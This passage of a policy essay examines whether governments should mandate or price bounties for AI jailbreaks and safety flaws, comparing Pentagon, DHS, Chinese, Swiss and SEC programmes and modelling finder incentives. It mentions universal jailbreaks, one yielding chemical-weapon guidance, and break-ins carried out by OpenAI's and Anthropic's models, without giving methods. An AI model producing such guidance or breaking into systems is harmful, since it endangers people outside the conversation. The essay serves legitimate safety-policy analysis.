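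Section 1542 does not set a price for rewards or define "bug". Klyman and colleagues drafted an amendment to add "unsafe model behaviors", but kept the funding condition and the word "may". The amendment would therefore have widened the bounty's scope without guaranteeing that anyone could take part.

The department has since paid people to find problems in AI models, though it is unclear whether section 1542 influenced this. Edwards (2023) reported in July, five months before the section became law, that the department was looking for companies to help it run a bounty for AI bias. The first exercise opened on January 29, 2024, and began with open-source chatbots. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024), participants could win a share of $24,000 for finding bias against legally protected groups. The department provided the money, and DefenseScoop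 reported that ConductorAI and Bugcrowd would score the entries.

A later pilot examined two possible uses of language models in military medicine: summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice. More than 200 people took part, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. They found over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025).

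These exercises are good evidence that a public agency can recruit outsiders to look for unsafe behavior as well as security holes. But they were much narrower than the program in section 1542, which was meant to cover any general-purpose model the department adopted.

The department did not need Congress's permission to pay people who find flaws. It has run bounties since Hack the Pentagon in 2016, and its digital and AI office, the CDAO, later announced a year-long bounty on some of the department's websites. Section 1542 could have required the department to keep paying for flaws in AI, but it uses the word "may", which makes the payments optional.

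Congress had used firmer language for the Department of Homeland Security. The SECURE Technology Act of 2018 gave the department 180 days to set up a pilot bug bounty that would pay people who found flaws. The act let the department set the amounts, and it offered $500 to $5,000 per flaw when it opened a larger program in 2021. CISA's 2020 directive covered far more agencies but required only a disclosure policy, not payment.

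### China's reporting rules

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, in effect since September 1, 2021, impose strict duties on companies and finders but leave rewards optional. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) explains that companies providing software or hardware must keep a channel open for reports, fix flaws promptly and warn affected users. They must also report each flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. A company that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (up to about $70,000). *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a legal guide, treats the reporting duty as current.

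Duan and Xie list the rewards in China's vulnerability disclosure rules under "encouraged activities", separately from the legal obligations. HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021) translates the clause as "Encourage network product providers to establish a reward mechanism". The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* places it in Article 7, alongside the two-day deadline. The drafters therefore considered rewards while writing companies' duties and chose not to require them.

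The rules bar finders from publishing a flaw before the company has dealt with it, unless they first assess the risk with the company and go through the authorities. Finders may not exaggerate the danger or release tools for exploiting the flaw. During major national events, they need approval from the Ministry of Public Security to publish anything about a flaw. They also may not give undisclosed details to anyone abroad except the company that provides the product.

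It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under these rules. If it did and Dana lived in China, she could tell Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about the flaw in their own models. Kuszmar gave the details to the CERT Coordination Center, but Dana could not, because the center is a foreign organization that does not make the products.

Rapid reporting also gives the state information it can use for attacks. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces how reports to the industry ministry can reach organizations with offensive missions, including an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. If a company pays a finder for a report, the ministry gets the same information free within two days. Katie Moussouris warned in The Record that Western bounty platforms working with Chinese researchers might have to hand over reports too.

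### Whistleblower awards in securities law

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a program that pays people for reporting violations of US securities law. Someone who voluntarily gives the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) original information can earn an award if the information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties and other sanctions. The SEC must then pay between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. In 2023 the SEC made its largest award, of almost $279 million.

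A percentage works here because a successful case produces a sum of money to divide. Congress did not have to estimate what each tip was worth, and penalties tend to be larger for more serious violations. The SEC pays from a fund of money collected from offenders, so the whistleblower does not have to negotiate with the company she reported. She can also challenge a refusal to pay in a federal appeals court, but not the size of an award within the legal range. None of the AI bounties' published terms include such an appeal.

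A reward set as a percentage of the penalty would pay Dana nothing, because the flaw she found is not a violation and so there is no penalty to share. This would be true even if her report were very useful and the company fixed the jailbreak the next morning.

An SEC-style award, set as a percentage of the penalty, would work better for an employee who knows that her company failed to report a critical safety incident, but its size would depend on the penalty the law allows. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so an award of 10% to 30% would be at most $100,000 to $300,000. The SEC's program would not pay for a single penalty of that size, because its threshold is more than $1 million. The EU's AI Act would allow a €600 million fine for a very large company, and the same percentages would then produce an award of €60 million to €180 million. An award that large might persuade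 an employee to risk her career, but it could also tempt her to wait while a small violation became a large one. The SEC can reduce an award if a whistleblower delays unreasonably.

The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois do not include awards. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill to protect employees who report AI risks or violations, but it does not include awards either. Another 2025 Senate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, proposed paying 10% to 30% of the resulting fines for tips about smuggled AI chips, not unsafe models.

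Securities law may already reward a few tips about AI safety. If a company misled its investors about a dangerous finding, an employee could report this to the SEC and might qualify for an award. This possibility has become more important since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had required employees to give up their right to such awards.

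### Do the mandates share something that commercial AI lacks?

The programs differ in who controls the money and the terms:

| Program | Must anyone pay? | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who sets the price | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss electronic voting | Yes | Swiss Post, with the canton responsible for ensuring payment | Swiss Post, partly using federal assumptions | Swiss Post | Swiss Post and YesWeHack |
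| Section 1542 | No, only development is compulsory | Defense Department | Congress in outline, the department in detail | Defense Department | Defense Department, which could hire contractors |
| Homeland Security pilot | Yes | The department | The department | The department | The department |
| China's 2021 rules | No | The company, if it chooses | The company | The company | The company |
| SEC whistleblower awards | Yes, if the case qualifies | SEC, from a fund of penalties | Congress | Congress sets the range and the SEC chooses within it | SEC, with limited appeals |

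The Swiss and American bounties all cover systems that a public body uses. This makes a mandate much easier to write, since the government can instruct its own officials, pay from its own budget, and refuse to buy from a supplier that will not cooperate.

Switzerland also has the advantage of a single voting system with a clear purpose. If a finder changes a vote without anyone noticing, the system has failed. With a jailbreak, someone must decide how much the answers would help a criminal, and the developer may have replaced the model before anyone agrees. Although failure is clearly defined in Switzerland, the government did not set the price of the reward.

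The law guarantees a reward under the SEC program and limits its size, even though the program covers thousands of private companies rather than one well-defined system, and the government is not their customer. This is possible because the statute defines the misconduct and an agency independent of the accused company decides whether the tip was useful. A legislature could require rewards for flaws in commercial AI without buying the product, but it would need a definition of a valid flaw, someone to judge reports and a source of money, all of which securities law gets from the enforcement case.

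In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight of in-use* (Vincent, 2026). The article describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would use this buying power to require disclosure. The bill would mainly cover companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to report national security incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering them, and material vulnerabilities within seven days of discovering that they were material.

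A jailbreak like Dana's could be reportable under that bill even if nobody had misused it, which would go further than any of the state laws. The department would be entitled to the information, but Vincent does not mention any reward for the person who found the flaw. The bill also might not cover Anthropic, which the Pentagon left out of its new AI agreements in May.

Congress could add a bounty to such contracts by restoring the stronger wording from the 2023 Senate bill and replacing "may carry out" with "shall". The Pentagon would then pay for reports of flaws in the models it uses. Some of those models run on classified networks, where Dana could not test them, and their safeguards may differ from those on the chatbot she pays for.

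## Why companies usually set the bounty terms

Legislators have almost never set the reward for finding a dangerous flaw, though they have often decided who must be told about it. Even Switzerland, which guarantees a reward, lets Swiss Post set the amount.

| Case | Who had to be told | Under what rule | Who set scope and price | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nobody outside the company | Voluntary commitment | Each company | Half of the 16 companies showed no sign of keeping the promise on outside reporting |
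| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The public, about safety frameworks but not particular flaws | Voluntary commitment | Each company | METR counted twelve published frameworks |
| AI companies' safety bounties | The company running the bounty | Contract | Each company | Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a biology jailbreak, OpenAI $50,000 and Google nothing |
| Inception jailbreak, 2025 | Nobody | Custom of coordinated disclosure | No reward | One company's reply became public, and the jailbreak worked on Claude again in 2026 |
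| Fable 5 jailbreak, 2026 | Nobody, under any known rule | None for the finding, export law for the response | No reward | Anthropic shut off two models |
| Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, 2026 | Unclear | Mostly the companies' own choice | No reward, since staff found them | Some victims waited about a month for notice |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | State offices, about critical safety incidents | Statute | Each company | No public figures on reports yet |
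| EU laws | The AI Office or cybersecurity agencies, about serious incidents and exploited flaws | Statute | Each company | No public figures on reports yet |
| Uber's payment to hackers, 2016 | The FTC and some data regulators | FTC demand and breach notification laws | Uber | A jury convicted Uber's security chief |
| Swiss electronic voting | A body that each canton names | Federal ordinance | Swiss Post, with federal influence on scope | Swiss Post paid €193,950 by June 2024 |

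Four reasons might justify letting companies set bounty terms: testing needs the owner's permission, there is no agreed way to measure the severity of an AI flaw, fixed prices go out of date, and guaranteed payment attracts weak reports. These reasons support some kinds of company control better than others.

### Permission to test

Companies began writing the rules partly because legislators had not. Elazari (2018), in *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy*, describes bounties as "private ordering", or companies regulating an activity through their own contracts. Anti-hacking laws were broad and unclear, so a company's promise to allow certain tests gave researchers a legal way to sell what they found. By 2018, bounty programs had invited more than 120,000 hackers to take part.

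Elazari considers this a step forward but criticizes the contracts, which companies and bounty platforms offer on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, often in several layers. Many of these contracts shift legal risk to the hacker instead of clearly authorizing access. If companies need control over the terms so that they can authorize access, terms that don't authorize it are a serious failing.

It is reasonable to require a company's permission for tests that could expose its payroll system or its customers' conversations to strangers. But the company can authorize a test without also setting the fee, and permission doesn't have to come from the owner. CISA decided that federal agencies' policies must eventually cover all their systems on the internet, and the British government has promised security researchers a statutory defense, according to Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not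 led to secure software*. When a developer lets people download a model, people can test it without touching the developer's computers.

### No agreed unit of severity

A law that set prices would need a way to rank flaws, which is harder than it looks even for ordinary software. The usual scale, CVSS, converts answers to a short list of questions into a score of up to 10. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) studies how well language models apply this scale to bounty reports. In one real case from the paper, reading one answer differently moves the score by up to 1.4 points, which can change the severity level. A leading model scored a report at 6.1 when it read the reporter's story as a whole and inferred an account takeover that the reporter had never claimed. When it separated the claims from the observed effects, it scored the same report at 4.2, which was closer to the official score.

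These differences can cost a finder money. According to its public price list, GitHub pays $2,000 for a medium-severity flaw and $5,000 for a high-severity one.

Severity ratings also depend on the scale used. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rates threats to systems built on language models using both CVSS and a method from OWASP, a software security group. It rates six threats as critical under OWASP's method and none under CVSS. This may be partly because OWASP's method considers how much an attacker stands to gain, while CVSS does not. Most of the jailbreak techniques also received the same severity level as one another, so neither scale would help much in deciding whether a jailbreak deserves $500 or $50,000.

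No severity scale designed for jailbreaks is widely accepted, so a legislature that wrote a full list of bounty prices now would probably get it wrong.

But AI companies already put prices on jailbreaks without an agreed scale. Anthropic and OpenAI define one narrow kind of finding, test it on a fixed set of questions and pay if it succeeds. A regulator could do the same for universal biology jailbreaks and ignore everything else. Letting the company be the only judge is also harder to defend without an agreed scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers publish their grading criteria and let a finder appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only if its leaders signed off, and it would have to include the decision in its published statistics.

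### When a finder takes part

The effect of a bounty's terms is easier to see with a simple model. Let *q* be the chance that the company accepts a report, *b* the payment, *c* the cost of the work and *v* the value of the publication that the finder gives up. Someone who cares only about average returns takes part if

*q* × *b* ≥ *c* + *v*.

Suppose a researcher has a 30% chance of success, the work would take $12,000 of her time, and she has no interest in publishing. A $35,000 bounty is worth $10,500 to her on average, so she does something else, but she would take part for a $50,000 bounty, which is worth $15,000. She would need a bounty of at least $12,000 ÷ 0.3, or $40,000. The odds and the cost of her time are invented, but the two bounties match Anthropic's and OpenAI's top prizes for biology jailbreaks.

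Secrecy makes the bounty less attractive. Suppose the researcher values publishing her work at $5,000, perhaps because it would help her get a job. She must sign the non-disclosure agreement before she starts, so she gives up the $5,000 for certain but has only a 30% chance of being paid. The company would now have to offer at least $17,000 ÷ 0.3, or about $56,700. Each dollar of lost publication value adds $3.33 to the necessary bounty. A company that requires secrecy may therefore be paying a lot for it, or losing researchers without noticing.

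Some researchers seem to stay away for this reason. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote an online commenter who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought signing the agreement was "a lot to ask". They also say many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead. This evidence is anecdotal, and a company can't easily count the people who never applied.

Better grading criteria could help as much as more money. If clear criteria helped the researcher improve her submission and raised her chances from 30% to 40%, the $35,000 bounty would be worth an expected $14,000 to her, and she would take part if she had no interest in publishing.

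Dana's position is different because she has already found her jailbreak. She can't recover the time she spent, so her remaining cost might be $1,000 for applying and taking the company's test. With a 30% chance of $35,000, she should go ahead unless she values being free to discuss the flaw at more than $9,500. For people who find a flaw by accident, secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than the size of the bounty, which matters more to professionals deciding where to spend the next three months.

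The model leaves out differences in people's motives and finances. Many people look for flaws out of curiosity or for recognition, so companies can pay less to attract them. Others can't afford a 70% chance of earning nothing. Katie Moussouris told Computer Weekly that bounties rely on "speculative labour" because someone who finds a flaw second or third gets no money.

### Prices that go out of date

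The best evidence on reward size comes from Google, which in July 2024 raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months starting that July.

Google received about 37% more distinct vulnerabilities, but the team could not confirm that the higher rewards caused the increase. The effect was clearer for exceptionally good reports, which rose from 1.5 a month to 4.7 as the average payment for them went from about $5,100 to $13,000. The number of flaws that Google rated high or critical rose by only 55%, even though the average payment more than tripled. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a few of them were unusually productive.

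Most of the team worked at Google, and six months is a short period. But two other Google bounties whose rewards had not changed showed no similar rise. The results suggest that higher rewards can attract much better work, so a legislature that set rewards too low could lose the most valuable findings.

Bounties may also need to rise as a program gets older. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) describes a payment that starts at *R*₀ and grows by a fixed amount *ε* each period, reaching *R*₀ + *εt* after time *t*. The increase compensates finders for the growing difficulty of finding each new flaw. The right *R*₀ and *ε* are hard to choose because they depend on how much work is left and how many people are competing for it.

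Companies are free to update their bounties, but they don't always do so. According to Wang and colleagues, Google barely changed its main rewards between 2013 and 2024. Moussouris told Lawfare that the bounty Netscape began and Mozilla later ran stayed at $500 from the mid-1990s until 2010. AI companies have moved faster, and OpenAI doubled its top biology prize in July 2026.

Bounty amounts can become outdated, which is a strong reason not to write a dollar amount into a statute. It's a much weaker reason to reject a minimum that an agency reviews each year, because a company could always pay more. But a company sometimes has good reason to pay less, as GitHub did in the summer of 2026, and a minimum could prevent that.

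### The flood of AI-written reports

On July 27, 2026, GitHub cut the rewards in its public bug bounty by at least half at every severity level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw now earns $10,000, down from $20,000 to $30,000 or more. GitHub (2026) said it had a growing queue and wanted fewer low-effort and AI-generated reports.

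GitHub moved its best rewards into a permanent private program, which pays $30,000 or more for a critical flaw and promises faster answers. A researcher can qualify with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. In the public program, people without a good enough record on HackerOne can submit at most four reports while they build that record.

On October 1, Google went further and froze part of its open-source bounty, which had paid between $100 and $31,337. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reported that the invalid submissions had overwhelmed both Google's engineers and the volunteers who maintain open-source projects. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, noted that Google still accepts reports about the program's supply chain, such as a flaw that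 would let an attacker tamper with code before release. Google has promised an update in early 2027.

An AI tool may be able to write a bug report for 50 cents. Even if only one report in a thousand earned a $20,000 reward, each would bring in $20 on average. Halving the reward would reduce that to $10, still 20 times the cost of writing the report. GitHub's limit of four reports therefore probably does more to discourage mass submissions than its lower rewards do.

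The company bears most of the cost. If rejecting a report takes $200 of an engineer's time and one report in twenty is valid, the company spends about $4,000 on reviews for each valid report before it pays any reward.

These cases do not show that guaranteed payment causes a flood of reports, because GitHub and Google had set their own terms and neither had to pay for invalid reports. According to Wang and colleagues, Google had kept the rewards in its open-source bounty at similar levels since 2022, so a sudden rise in rewards doesn't explain the surge either. Instead, plausible reports had become easier to write.

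The cases do show why a company needs to be able to change its rules quickly. GitHub could not have moved money from strangers to people with a record of good work if a law had fixed one price for everyone. A law requiring Google to keep its bounty open would have left its engineers and volunteers still reading the reports. Any law that made bounties compulsory would at least have to let companies limit submissions per person, require a working demonstration and close the bounty temporarily in an emergency.

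Automated testing could filter out invalid jailbreaks, but many AI-written prompts might be valid, and the company would have to pay for them.

### The case for compulsory scope and price

Companies may pay too little because other people suffer most of the harm. Sprague and Wagner (2018) show this with a standard economic model in *Economic Motivations for Software Bug Bounties*. Let *x* be the effort spent finding flaws, *D*(*x*) the expected damage to everyone and *C*(*x*) the cost of the effort. Society does best where −*D*′(*x*) = *C*′(*x*), the point at which the last dollar of effort prevents a dollar of damage. A developer counts only the damage it suffers itself, so it stops searching earlier. In the simplest version of the model, the developer suffers no damage and does not search at all.

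Real developers lose money and customers when their products cause harm, but they may still set bounties too low. The researcher needs a bounty of at least $40,000 to look for a biology jailbreak, because her search would take $12,000 of work and have a 30% chance of success. Suppose finding one would save the company $36,000 in expected losses and save everyone else $364,000. The company won't offer more than $36,000, so she doesn't look, even though her search would have been worth $120,000 on average (30% of the combined $400,000).

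OpenAI's prices fit this account fairly well, since it can pay far more for a way to break into its own systems than for a jailbreak that endangers other people. But it still pays $50,000 for the jailbreak, so it must expect some benefit. Sprague and Wagner suspect that bounties may benefit developers most by making legislators less likely to impose liability. If they are right, the threat of regulation may already be raising bounties.

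A finder also has little bargaining power when only one company will buy her work. In an example from Sprague and Wagner, a search would cost a developer $500 in-house and an outsider $100, so any price in between would leave both better off. A developer with no competition for the finding has an incentive to offer close to $100. *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs* (Zrahia, 2024) describes a "grey" market in which brokers and governments buy ordinary software flaws, often for more than the maker would pay. That market gives finders some leverage, but it can put users at risk because a buyer may want to exploit the flaw instead of fixing it.

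Even when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a non-disclosure agreement can leave the finder with a single buyer.

Companies can also change the terms while someone is still working on a report. GitHub kept its old prices for reports it had already received, but someone who had spent June on a critical flaw and submitted it in August could lose $10,000 or more. Anthropic and OpenAI have also changed what their jailbreak bounties cover. A law could require companies to give a few months' notice before cutting a bounty, without setting the price.

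Proposals to make companies pay are more than twenty years old. Barnes (2004), in *Deworming the Internet*, called for mandatory bug bounties after law enforcement and the market had failed to stop malicious programs from spreading between computers. Frei and Artes (2013), in *International Vulnerability Purchase Program (IVPP)*, proposed buying flaws before criminals could. Large software makers would pay $150,000 for each flaw (KrebsOnSecurity, 2013). Regional centers would receive the reports, and separate technical centers would check them. The cost would have been less than 1% of annual revenue for the ten companies with the most flaws in 2012.

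Frei and Artes argued that such a program could outbid criminals. A thief won't pay more for a flaw than he expects to steal with it, and victims usually lose far more than the thief gains. Their argument is persuasive for credit card theft but less so for biological weapons, since a terrorist group isn't trying to make a profit.

Zrahia goes further than most economists by recommending that governments promote or require bounties. He compared bounties with government purchases of unknown flaws and with secure development combined with professional testing, and rated bounties best overall. He acknowledges that his ratings are subjective, and he published them in February 2024, before AI tools made invalid reports so easy to produce.

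### What could go wrong with a compulsory price

A bounty that is affordable when flaws are rare could become too expensive if they are common. If a developer with $500 million in revenue had to pay $150,000 for each universal jailbreak, 20 would cost $3 million, or 0.6% of revenue, while 300 would cost $45 million, or 9%. With 300, the developer would also have to argue with finders over how many were really different. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models he helped test, by combining simple public techniques.

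Paying for every jailbreak may be a poor use of money unless many of them share a cause, even if, as supporters could argue, a developer whose model has 300 universal jailbreaks ought to pay heavily. eWeek's *Bug Bounties Fail to Find Many Software Flaws, Researchers Say* describes a market model in which bounties mainly removed the easy flaws, while paying specialists to build tools that find whole classes of flaws did more for security. The AI equivalent might be paying for a better classifier instead of another jailbreak prompt.

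Very high prices could also draw people away from preventing flaws. Moussouris has warned of a "perverse incentive", and Computer Weekly reported her concern that rewards of $250,000 could persuade a company's own security staff to leave and collect them. She also thinks attackers will always be able to outbid defenders, which contradicts Frei and Artes.

Paying for a report doesn't get the flaw fixed. Moussouris says her firm often finds "a big pile of unfixed bugs" at companies with well-funded programs. She would rather make software companies liable for insecure code. Liability would give a company a reason to count other people's losses when it sets its prices, and a court could set damages after seeing the harm. But damages would come too late for a catastrophe, and liability may discourage companies from accepting reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' warning that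 a record of a known risk could help plaintiffs prove negligence.

Robert Graham, who ran the firm Errata Security, had a broader objection to the 2013 proposal. He supported voluntary bounties but not compulsory ones, because he thought companies benefited the public by improving products quickly without second-guessing every decision. He also argued that most data breaches came from stolen passwords, deception and badly configured systems rather than flaws in commercial software. His first argument still has some force, but his second doesn't apply well to jailbreaks, because they attack the commercial product's own safeguards.

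Public money could raise prices without forcing companies to pay. *Privatizing Cybersecurity* recommends tax benefits and liability protection to increase what finders earn in the legitimate market, and brokers to make sales easier. But taxpayers would then be paying to find faults in the products of some of the world's most valuable companies.

### Rules for everything except the price

A legislature could avoid most of these problems by regulating how companies treat finders and letting the companies decide what to pay. It would require each large developer to have a channel for reports, answer them by a deadline, offer finders a safe harbor and limit how long it can demand their silence. CISA has imposed a version of these duties on federal agencies since 2020, and the EU will require makers of many digital products to have a reporting channel from December 2027.

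In the model, these rules help even though *b* stays the same. A clear channel and a safe harbor reduce *c*, because the researcher spends less time looking for the right person and faces less legal risk. A limit on secrecy reduces *v*. If it cut the value of lost publication from $5,000 to $1,000, the researcher would take part for about $43,300 instead of $56,700, and OpenAI's $50,000 would be enough.

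Dana would benefit too. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed evidence of a universal jailbreak to the safety address at xAI, now SpaceXAI. The email included redacted proof that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. An automated message would meet a deadline for acknowledging reports, so the company would also need a deadline for telling the finder whether it accepts the report and what it plans to do.

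This would be expensive during a flood of AI-written reports. A law could let companies use GitHub's approach and limit unproven senders to a few reports at a time, with an exception for anyone who provides strong evidence of severe harm. It could also let a company reject a prompt that fails an automated test, as long as the finder can ask a person to review the rejection.

The limit on secrecy would need the most care, because a rule that allowed full publication of a biology jailbreak after 90 days could help someone build a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Finders could also tell governments and the other affected developers.

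Companies might respond by paying less, since silence is part of what they are buying. In the example, the researcher would still come out ahead unless the company cut its bounty by more than about $13,300. A company that mainly wanted silence might close its bounty program. Others would probably keep theirs open, since Google lets finders publish and still pays them, though not for jailbreaks.

Letting companies choose what they pay would also let them ignore harm to outsiders when they set the price. A developer could meet every deadline, protect every finder and still offer nothing for a universal biology jailbreak. Dana would probably still report hers, because she has already done the work. But the researcher who needs $40,000 before she starts would not look for one, so the company would have no report to answer.
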